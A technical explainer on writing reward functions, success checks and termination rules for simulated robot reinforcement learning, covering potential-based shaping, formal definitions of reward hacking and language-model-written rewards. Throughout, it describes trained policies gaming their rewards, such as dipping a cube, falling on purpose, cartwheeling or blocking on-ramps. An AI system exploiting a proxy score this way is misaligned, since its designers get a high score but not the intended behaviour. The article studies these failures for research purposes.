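# Specifying Simulated Robot Tasks in Natural Language: How Rewards, Success Conditions and Termination Rules Go Wrong

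## The four parts of a simulated robot task

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error against a numerical score. Roboticists often run it inside a physics simulator, which computes how objects such as an arm, a table and a cube would move under the forces on them, because a simulator can run hundreds of attempts at once and a dropped cube does no damage. Someone has to write the task down before training can start, usually in four parts: a task description in ordinary words, a success condition that decides whether the robot did the task, a shaped reward that scores its progress along the way, and termination rules that end an attempt. There is normally a time limit as well. People wrote all of this by hand until about 2023, but language models now write some or all of it.

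The parts can conflict with each other, and each can differ from what its author meant. These mismatches matter more here than in instructions for a person, because a person usually guesses the intention, whereas the training procedure uses only the score.

### How a robot learns in a simulator

The simulator advances time in short steps, for instance 50 per second. The *state* at each step is the position and velocity of every joint and object. The *policy*, the trained program that controls the robot, receives some or all of that state and returns an *action*, such as a torque for each joint. The simulator then computes the next state, and a reward function turns the result into a number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from reset to end. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines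 such a process by its states, its actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward that follows each step.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which Singh and colleagues used in their experiments, a reward of 1 that arrives after 200 steps adds only about 0.13 to the return.

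The training algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected return. It runs the current policy in many copies of the simulator, estimates which actions led to more reward than usual, adjusts the policy to make those actions more likely, and repeats. In Isaac Lab-Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task*, a tutorial in which a robot arm learns to lift objects to target positions, this takes 12,000 rounds on 512 simultaneous copies, or about six hours on one graphics card.

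### A cube, a marker and two seconds

An example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-writing methods, illustrates the four parts. The designer wants a robot arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The description, the three reward terms and the two-second test below come from that example. The remaining numbers come from working tasks and complete the example.

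| Part | In the cube task | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker." | People, and any language model that writes or grades the task |
| Success condition | Cube within 2.5 cm of the marker for 100 steps in a row (two seconds) | The evaluator |
| Shaped reward | A reach term, a lift term and a hold term, added up at every step | The learning algorithm |
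| Termination rule | The episode ends if the cube falls off the table | The learning algorithm |
| Time limit | The episode stops after 250 steps (five seconds) | The program that runs the episodes |

The 2.5 cm tolerance is the default in the source code for *pick_cube*, a task in the widely used robot simulation toolkit ManiSkill. The task also requires the arm to be nearly still. The five-second episode and the rule that a drop ends it follow the lifting task in Isaac Lab-Arena's *Environment Setup and Validation*.

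The designer wants a two-second hold and the success condition tests for it, but the description never mentions the duration. Someone who read only the description could fairly accept a hold of half a second. A *specification gap* is a difference like this, either between what the designer meant and a written part of the task or between two written parts.

The reward could look like this:

$$r_t = \bigl[1 - \tanh(10\,d_t)\bigr] + \min(h_t/h^*,\,1) + b_t$$

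Here $d_t$ is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube, $h_t$ is the cube's height above its resting place, $h^*$ is the marker's height, and $b_t$ is 1 when the cube is within 2.5 cm of the marker and 0 otherwise. The reach term comes from SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, an older tutorial for the simulator ManiSkill is built on. It is 0.04 at a distance of 20 cm, 0.54 at 5 cm and 1 at contact, so every centimetre of approach improves the score. The tutorial's lift term divides the cube's height by 2 cm and has no upper limit. Lifting the cube 20 cm would earn 10 points a step, ten times the most that reaching can earn, so a policy trained on it would score highest by raising the cube as far as the arm can reach. The cap at 1 in the formula above removes that incentive.

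### Why designers add shaping

Rewarding only success would be simpler, and many toolkits offer such a *sparse* reward. In ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building*, it is +1 in a success state, −1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else. This reward adds nothing to the definition of the task beyond the success and failure conditions, but it is very hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random and rarely touches the cube, so it gets zero in episode after episode, with no information about which action to change. Even if the arm had by luck already brought the cube to the marker, and each further random action had a 90 per cent chance of keeping it there, the cube would stay there for all 100 steps only about once in 38,000 tries.

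Shaping adds reward where the policy would otherwise receive zero. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason so many real tasks need shaping. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off between the two kinds of reward. A completion flag may match the designer's intention well but be too sparse to train on, while a policy trains quickly on a shaped reward but may learn to do something the designer didn't intend.

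In the cube task, a policy could repeatedly hold the cube at the marker for 99 steps and then let it dip for one. It would lose the reward for holding on only one step in a hundred, so its return would barely change, but it would never satisfy the success condition. Scoring highly on the written reward, or on the written success condition, without doing what the author meant is called *reward hacking*. It requires no cunning from the policy, because the dip lowers the return so little that training barely discourages it. Theorists have since given the term a stricter, mathematical definition.

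### Where each part lives in the code

In the idealized format, the learning algorithm receives the reward and the end-of-episode signal, only the evaluator uses the success checker (the code for the success condition), and the description is for people. Working toolkits differ from this in several ways, and those differences determine what a policy learns from.

Gymnasium, the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, has no dedicated place for two of the four parts, the goal in words and the success condition. According to Gymnasium's *Env* reference, each call to the step function returns an observation, a reward, a flag for termination, a flag for truncation (which covers time limits), and a dictionary of diagnostic information. A designer who wants to record success has to put it in the dictionary. Many older benchmark tasks have no success condition. In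 Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup*, the goal is for a humanoid lying on the ground to stand up and stay standing. The reward at each step is the height of its torso divided by 0.05, plus 1, minus penalties for large torques and hard impacts. The task never terminates, and the time limit is 1,000 steps. A torso height of one metre therefore contributes 20 points a step, while the torque penalty, with the default weights and limits, cannot exceed about 0.27. The reward doesn't depend on whether the humanoid is on its feet, so one that propped its torso at the same height in some other way would get the same 20 points. Because the task has no separate success condition, the return is the only measure of performance.

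ManiSkill keeps a success checker separate from the reward and runs it at every step. Its PushCube task succeeds when the cube's horizontal position falls inside a circle on the table. The check ignores height and speed, so a cube sliding through the circle passes, and so would one flying over it. In ManiSkill's blank task template (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.template*), a success or a failure also sets the termination flag, and the reward function can read the result. The shaped reward in ManiSkill's source code for *stack_cube* uses that result, replacing the staged reward with a flat 8 whenever the checker reports success. In Isaac Lab-Arena, by contrast, the success function of a reinforcement learning task returns false throughout training, according to *Tasks Design*. The policy therefore learns only from shaped terms, drops and time-outs, and the success condition applies only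 during evaluation.

The description is usually in a comment, which the computer ignores, so no error appears when the comment and the code no longer match. The task catalogue in ManiSkill's *mani_skill* reference contains a small current example. For two drawing tasks, the comment gives the success tolerance as 5 cm from the target outline. The constant named THRESHOLD, presumably the one the checker applies, is 0.1 in one task and 0.025 in the other, which are twice and half the stated figure. The description of the task that draws an arbitrary outline also still specifies a triangle, most likely a leftover from copying. Anyone who trained on these tasks would be using a different tolerance from the one in the comment.

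OmniGibson, the simulator of Stanford's BEHAVIOR project on household activities, checks for success as part of its termination conditions. According to BEHAVIOR's *Tasks* documentation, each condition returns whether the episode is over and whether it succeeded. The sample navigation task ends in success when the robot comes within 0.36 m of the goal, which is about the robot's own width. The goal reward has a weight of 10, progress towards the goal a weight of 1 and collisions a penalty weight of 0.1, so 100 penalised collisions would cancel the reward for arriving. The episode also ends after 500 steps or after more than 500 collisions. If the counter adds at most one collision per step, the collision limit can never take effect.

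The toolkits also differ on what running out of time means. OmniGibson classes a time-out as a failure condition, alongside falling over. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* guide treats a practical cut-off as external to the task. The robot was in an ordinary state when time ran out, so the learning algorithm should estimate how much reward would have followed. After a true termination, it should count no further reward. Until version 0.26 of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, one "done" flag covered both events, and much learning code treated every time-out as a true termination.

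### The reward design problem

Once the reward and the grade are separate things, choosing a reward becomes an optimisation problem in its own right. Singh and colleagues set it out in 2009, and later work writes it as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(A_M(R))\bigr]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration. $A_M$ is the training procedure, which takes a reward $R$ and produces a policy in environment $M$. $F$ is that policy's *fitness*, or benchmark score. We take the expectation because two training runs on the same reward can turn out differently. In the cube task, $F$ is the share of episodes with a full two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give $F = 0.8$. Testing one $R$ takes a complete training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a sample budget of five rounds with ten candidate rewards each, at a million simulated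 steps per candidate, or 50 million steps for one task.

The reward that produces the highest fitness does not have to resemble the fitness function. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one on every step when it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards based on the agent's hunger and thirst. The best one gave a penalty of 0.05 per step when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, and 0.01 when it was only hungry. It produced higher fitness than every reward based on hunger alone, even though the fitness function does not include thirst. Fitness peaked when thirst added 0.04 to the penalty, and some rewards made quenched thirst so valuable that agents drank reliably but achieved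 little fitness.

The lift term in the cube task serves the same purpose as the thirst penalty. The robot isn't graded on height itself, but rewarding height helps the policy learn to hold the cube. With the wrong weight, the term can instead lead the policy to pursue height at the expense of the hold.

Ma and colleagues adapted the formula to language models by adding a text string that specifies the task and asking for reward code that maximises $F$. The string guides whoever writes the reward, but the quantity to be maximised is still $F$. They call $F$ the ground truth, which fairly describes its role in their experiments, but it is still a function that somebody wrote. On the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks in their study, $F$ is a yes-or-no success test from the benchmark, with thresholds that the benchmark's designers chose. For the cube, $F$ checks only for two seconds near the marker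 and does not measure how the arm behaves meanwhile. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a sample human rating of two out of five for a hold that succeeds while the arm repeatedly jerks. A perfect solution to the reward design problem would deliver the highest possible $F$. Whether it also delivered what the designer wanted would depend on how well $F$ captured that, which solving the problem does not check.

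### Who writes the parts

For most of the field's history, the researcher who built a benchmark also wrote its reward function, typically by trial and error. The reward function shipped with an environment is called the *reference reward*.

The reward was the first part to be automated. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through simple rewards in 2009, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces the work that followed. By 2010, Barto and two colleagues had evolved small reward programs, and Singh, Lewis and a third researcher had worked on tuning rewards by gradient methods. In 2019, a system called AutoRL tuned predefined reward terms on a large scale. These methods either needed a great many training runs or could adjust only a form of reward that a person had already chosen. Language models eased both limits, because a model that can program can propose a plausible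 reward from the task description and the environment's code. In 2023, a system called Language to Rewards had a model fill in templates and set the parameters of hand-made reward functions. Eureka, released later that year, let GPT-4 write the reward code freely, and Text2Reward took a similar approach.

Later work automated the other parts too. Some recent methods do without the benchmark score during the search and use a model that can interpret images to judge from video frames whether the robot did the task, so the task description becomes the standard for grading. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) generates whole environments. One language model proposes a task in a sentence or two, and another turns that description into code for the scene, the reward and the termination rule. People supplied the prompts, the simulator, the robot and a few seed descriptions.

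## What theory says about shaped rewards

A shaped reward, whether written by a person or a language model, adds rewards for progress to the task's own reward, and these additions can change which policy is best. In 1999, theorists identified the class of additions that leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. That class is narrow, and most robot rewards fall outside it.

### A progress bonus that rewards circling

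Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

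Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four positions followed by a goal. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first position to the goal returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. Adding a bonus of 3 to each of the three forward moves before the last raises this return to 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the bicycle where it started. A hundred of these round trips before the ride to the goal would raise the return to 206, and each additional trip would add 1 more.

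Discounting can hide this fault. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 103, so the best policy still heads for the goal. If the designer doubles the bonus to 6, going back and forth is worth about 202 and the direct ride about 112, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

### Rewarding differences in potential

The remedy comes from the paper that Klassen's slides present. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add the following reward to every move from $s$ to $s'$:

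$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back loses it. Adding this reward provably does not change which policies are best.

The proof is short if we add up the shaping reward over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

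The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the robot arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, both times multiplied by the same power of γ. These pairs cancel, so the sum telescopes and only the terms for the first and last states remain. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the policy. If the last term is zero, the shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In an endless task with γ below 1, the last term shrinks to zero.

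This example reuses the row of four positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a potential of 0 at the goal, and γ = 0.9 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Move | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Second to third | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 2.16 |
| Third to fourth | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 | 1.701 |
| Fourth to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | −6.561 |
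| Total | | 0 |

An extra round trip between the first two positions earns a shaping reward of 2.7 on the way out and 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 on the way back, so the shaping total is still 0. The two rides differ only in their original rewards, which total 70.2 for the direct ride and 55.0 for the ride with the detour.

Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, so a nearly best policy also stays nearly best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment. Without that knowledge, any other addition, apart from rescaling the reward, may change the best policy. The bonus of 3 with γ = 0.99 does not have the safe form, though it happened to do no harm in that row of positions.

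The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. The ideal potential would be the highest return achievable from each state, because the next reward alone would then show which action is best. Nobody has that function before training, so designers approximate it. In one of the 1999 experiments, a program crossed a grid where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8. Dividing the remaining distance by 0.8 gives roughly the number of moves still needed, and the potential was the negative of that number. The paper reports that potentials like this can cut learning time substantially. Wiewiora later proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates of each action's value.

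### Where an episode stops

Robots train in episodes that end, and the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can then change which policy is best, because the policy influences where the episode ends. Grześ (2017) gives a small counterexample in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an end state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to an end state with reward 100 and potential 10. The second action is better, but with shaping the first earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ. Shaping therefore favors the worse action whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it is in practically every robot task.

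The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final move, but the same problem then arises in the states just before the end, whose potentials can also differ. Zeroing the potential gives the step that completes the task a large negative shaping reward, the −9 in the table. This looks odd, but it cancels the bonuses the policy received along the way.

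Grześ also applies the rule to time limits, but the correct potential there depends on the learning code. An algorithm that follows Gymnasium's advice on time-outs treats the episode as continuing, so the potential should keep its ordinary value at the cut-off. Setting it to zero would bring the distortion back with the opposite sign.

### Why most written rewards lack this form

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler, direct shaping without the guarantee. The cube task uses its reach term, 1 − tanh(10*d*), directly, so a gripper resting against the cube receives 1 at every step, or 250 over the episode. If the same expression were used as a potential with γ = 0.99, moving from 5 cm away to contact would give about 0.45 once, and each step of resting there would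 then give −0.01.

One reason designers don't write rewards this way is that the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy for an existing reward, and many environments have no reward apart from the shaping. In Gymnasium's Humanoid Standup, the torso-height term *is* the task. Other terms are meant to change the best policy. A designer adds a torque penalty because the best policy would otherwise be violent, and a penalty that depends on the action can't be written as a difference in potential between states. Potentials can also give weak or misleading signals from one step to the next. At 50 steps a second, a gripper 2 cm from the cube that closes in at 2.5 cm per second would earn −0.003 for that step, although it is approaching, because discounting lowers the potential by more than half a millimetre of progress raises it. The total over the episode is still correct,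 but a learning algorithm has to discover that.

Language models write shaped rewards in the same ways. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models write shaping code, mostly for small grid worlds. They state that nothing forces this code into the potential form. It leaves out the discount factor and includes terms such as penalties for standing still. A one-time bonus for a milestone, such as picking up a key, can't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best. Bonuses given at every step are worse in tasks that end, because they can make prolonging the episode more rewarding than finishing the task.

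### Weights, and a formula meant to fix them

Outside the safe form, the result depends on the relative size of the terms. In 2022, Pan and two colleagues proposed three types of misspecified reward, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A misweighted reward has the right terms in the wrong proportions, as when the uncapped lift term made height worth ten times as much as reaching. A reward with an ontological error substitutes a different quantity for the intended one, such as average speed for commuting time. A reward with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

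Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, tried to remove misweighting with a fixed formula. In their system, ARCHIE, a user describes a task in words, including the geometry of success and failure, and GPT-4 turns the description into code for the reward, the success condition and the failure condition. Their example of what can go wrong is a reward a model might write for pushing an object to a target:

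$$r = -d + \begin{cases} b & \text{if the robot is touching the object}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the object to the target. They tested the weight $b$ on a point moving in a plane, with the object permanently attached so that the bonus never stopped. Over ten random seeds each, training went well with $b = 1$ and much worse with $b = 10$. Their explanation is that a large constant makes all positions look nearly alike. In episodes of fixed length, a constant bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the larger bonus would impair learning without changing which policy is best. If arrival ended the episode, the larger bonus would also make it worthwhile to delay arriving.

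ARCHIE leaves the shaping terms as GPT-4 wrote them and adds a terminal reward for success,

$$R_F = 10 \cdot T \cdot \max\Bigl(\sum \text{bonuses},\; 1\Bigr)$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of steps and the bonuses are the positive shaping terms at the successful step. The guarantee is that $R_F$ is at least ten times everything the policy could have collected on the way. It holds if every bonus is at least as large at the moment of success as at any earlier step. Penalties only lower the total, so the rewards over the episode can't exceed the sum of the bonuses. Under the condition, no step's bonuses exceed those of the last step, so that sum is at most $T$ times the final bonuses, and the terminal reward is ten times as much again.

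Many ordinary tasks break this condition, which Turcato and colleagues call reasonable for reward shaping. Placing an object, for example, requires the robot to let go of it. Suppose touching the object earns 20 per step, there are no other bonuses, and success requires release. The bonuses at success are then 0, so the terminal reward is its minimum, 10*T*. A policy that holds the object for all *T* steps earns 20*T* minus the distance penalties, about twice what it would earn by finishing promptly.

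That comparison leaves out discounting, as the guarantee itself does. ARCHIE's experiments used γ = 0.99 and *T* = 1,000. A bonus of 20 a step is then worth at most 2,000 in total, against 10,000 for finishing, and a holding bonus would have to exceed about 100 a step to make holding on the better policy. Discounting therefore fixes this example, but it would not fix a similar one. Unlike the formula, the code that ARCHIE's prompt requires substitutes 1 for the bonuses only when they add up to exactly zero. If some small positive term, say 0.01, remains at success, the terminal reward is 10 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 100. A touching bonus of just 2 a step is worth about 200 under the same discounting, so the best policy is to hold on.

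A terminal reward this large also makes any mistake in the success condition more harmful. Suppose the cube task uses ARCHIE's formula and the checker omits the two-second hold. At the marker the three terms add up to about 3, so the terminal reward is 10 × 250 × 3 = 7,500, while shaping can add no more than 750 over a whole episode. Even with the formula working as designed, swinging the cube through the marker once, in the first second, would bring ten times as much reward as any careful hold.

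The experiments support the formula as an aid to learning. Turcato and colleagues first tested it on three simple tasks in a two-dimensional simulation: lifting, sliding and placing a block. They had GPT-4 write ten rewards with the formula and ten without, and trained ten policies on each. Training with the formula solved all three tasks consistently, while results without it were much more erratic. They then tested ten tasks on a simulated two-armed ABB YuMi robot, training three policies per reward. GPT-4's rewards led to high success rates on most of these tasks. A reward based only on distance solved a few, with low success rates, and control programs written directly by GPT-4 solved none. The distance-only reward is a weak stand-in for what a careful engineer would write. GPT-4 also wrote the success conditions, so the success rates are presumably only as trustworthy as those conditions.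 The team also ran some of the trained policies on the real robot, which at least shows that those movements were physically usable.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

ARCHIE's guarantee concerns one way in which a reward can mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a written reward, or *proxy*, can be relied on never to mislead at all. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

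$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while making the true result worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no two sets of rooms are ranked in opposite orders, but the pair is still hackable when the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

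Skalse and colleagues proved that, when policies can choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is indifferent between all policies. The paper's abstract mentions only the second exception. A policy's return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions don't increase fastest in the same direction, there is always some direction in which one rises and the other falls, and a small change of policy can follow it.

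Potential-based shaping is consistent with this result because it changes every policy's return by the same constant. The shaped and unshaped rewards therefore rank all policies identically, so the pair is unhackable. Almost any other simplification of a reward, or addition to it, is hackable in principle.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also have volume, meaning that it contains at least one policy for which every small change in the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Restricting attention to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because those sets have volume too. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but a 2026 paper found that this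 second theorem needs one more condition. The policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line, because if they do, two rewards can only agree completely or disagree completely. This exception for finite lists has little practical value. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog post by one of the original paper's authors, explains that the unhackable proxy is essentially the true reward with a tiny change.

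### Weaker definitions and replies

Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition arguably too strict. One pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts harmless policies that score badly on the proxy but behave very well. It also doesn't measure the degree of the problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a proxy and a true reward to be a hackable pair does not tell us whether the resulting policy performs well or badly, let alone catastrophically.

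Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive normally. A policy trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

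This definition yields a bound that a designer can compute. If the correlation is $r$, the gain in true reward over the base policy is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\Bigl(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr)$$

with both gains in standard deviations. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound falls to −0.25 and guarantees no improvement. The formula suggests penalising departures from the base policy during training, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in, among others, three simulated environments that Pan's group had earlier used to study reward hacking. Higher numbers are better:

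| True reward (median of five runs) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the $\chi^2$ penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three, but in the pandemic simulation it also kept the policy close to a mediocre baseline. The figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which a designer without access to the true reward would have to guess. The method is also harder to apply to robot tasks, because it needs a base policy that is already somewhat competent. An untrained arm almost never brings the cube to the marker, so the true reward is zero throughout its attempts and has no variation to correlate with.

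Later work has mostly built on the weaker definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy under its repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, instead of a single proxy.

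*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the paper that corrected the theorem about finite lists, extends the question from wrong rewards to wrong physics. Two models of how the world responds to actions are *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that even restricting the choice to a finite list does not prevent it in general. A simulator is one such model, so if its friction is slightly off, a grasp that scores better in simulation may be worse on the real arm even when the reward is perfect. The paper does derive a limit on how far ahead a policy can plan before the reversals could exceed a chosen size.

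### From theorems to trained robots

Most of these results concern the best policy or the ranking of all policies, but training is not guaranteed to find the best policy or to follow the ranking. In ARCHIE's test with the attached object, changing a constant from 1 to 10 spoiled the learning, even though the change does not affect the ranking when episodes have a fixed length. A flaw in a reward can also go unnoticed for years because no algorithm is good enough to find it. Skalse and colleagues cite HalfCheetah, a standard simulated runner, for which a stronger training method in 2021 found a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. They also describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. None of the theorems here can be used to predict when that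 collapse will happen.

The theorems also don't show how often reward hacking happens. By Skalse and colleagues' count, Pan's group deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five but not in the other four. That is roughly what one should expect, because a reward can meet the definition of hackable by misranking a single pair of policies. So only experiments can establish how often a given way of writing rewards goes wrong.

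The assumptions also fit robots only loosely. The proof covers finitely many states, but joint angles and velocities are continuous. A neural network of fixed size can represent only a small subset of all possible policies. For infinite policy sets without volume, the 2022 paper gives one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that does not. The theorem as it stands also doesn't cover the cube's two-second hold, because whether the cube has stayed put for 100 steps depends on the past. A designer would have to add a counter to the state.

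The largest gap is that the theorems take the true reward as given. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, it is another function in the code, but the designer of the cube task has only the written success test. A jerky hold passes that test just as a smooth one does, so a proof that shaping preserves the ranking under the test doesn't rule out a jerky hold.

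## How termination rules change what a reward is worth

A termination rule can reverse what the other rewards encourage, even if it adds no reward itself. Ending an episode removes whatever reward, positive or negative, would have followed. Training therefore favours policies that keep the episode going when that future reward is positive, and policies that end it, even by falling over, when it is negative.

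### Falling at once and never arriving

Suppose a walking robot loses 1 point per step, to encourage speed, loses 10 for a fall, and gains 20 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. Both the fall and the goal end the episode. Falling on the first step returns −1 − 10 = −11, while walking to the goal returns −50 + 20 = −30, so the better policy is to fall immediately. Raising the goal reward above 39, or the fall penalty above 29, makes walking to the goal return more. This may not be enough in practice, because an untrained policy has never reached the goal. In the episodes it has tried, staggering for 100 steps before a fall returns far less than falling at once, so it can learn to fall at once and then never reach the goal.

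Suppose instead that the robot gains 1 point for every step it stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, and 100 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. It earns 150 points if it walks to the goal in 50 steps, but 1,000 if it stands still for the whole episode.

Both cases follow from one inequality. Let $g$ be the payment for ending the episode on the current step. If the policy carries on instead, it earns $r$ on each of $n$ further steps and a payment $g'$ on the last of them. Ending now is better when

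$$g > r\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^n) + \gamma^n g' = r\,\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n g'$$

For the falling robot, $g$ is −10 and the right-hand side is −29 without discounting, or about −26 with γ = 0.99, so falling is better in both cases. For the standing robot, $g$ is 100 and the right-hand side is 950 without discounting but only 99 with γ = 0.99, which makes walking to the goal slightly better. With γ = 0.995 the right-hand side is about 197, and standing still is better again. Whether this robot walks therefore depends on γ, a setting of the learning algorithm that no task description includes.

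The sign of a per-step reward matters here only because episode length can vary. A negative step reward is safe if only success can end the episode, and a positive one is safe if only failure can. Many robot tasks can end either in a fall or at a goal, so neither sign is safe alone, and the designer has to set a separate reward or penalty for each ending.

### The same bias in learned rewards

The cleanest experiments come from imitation learning, where nobody writes the reward by hand. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies a method in which a classifier estimates the probability *D* that a movement came from an expert's demonstration and not from the policy. The policy gets more reward for movements that look like the expert's. Of two common formulas for this reward, −log(1 − *D*) is never negative and log *D* is never positive. Most code implicitly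 gives zero reward after an episode ends, so the first formula discourages ending and the second encourages it, whatever the expert did.

The example has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal, while a looping policy returns from the midpoint to the start once before finishing. Under the positive formula with an ideally trained classifier, the reward is about 0.30 for moving to the midpoint, 0.48 for moving to the goal and zero for moving back. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the loop.

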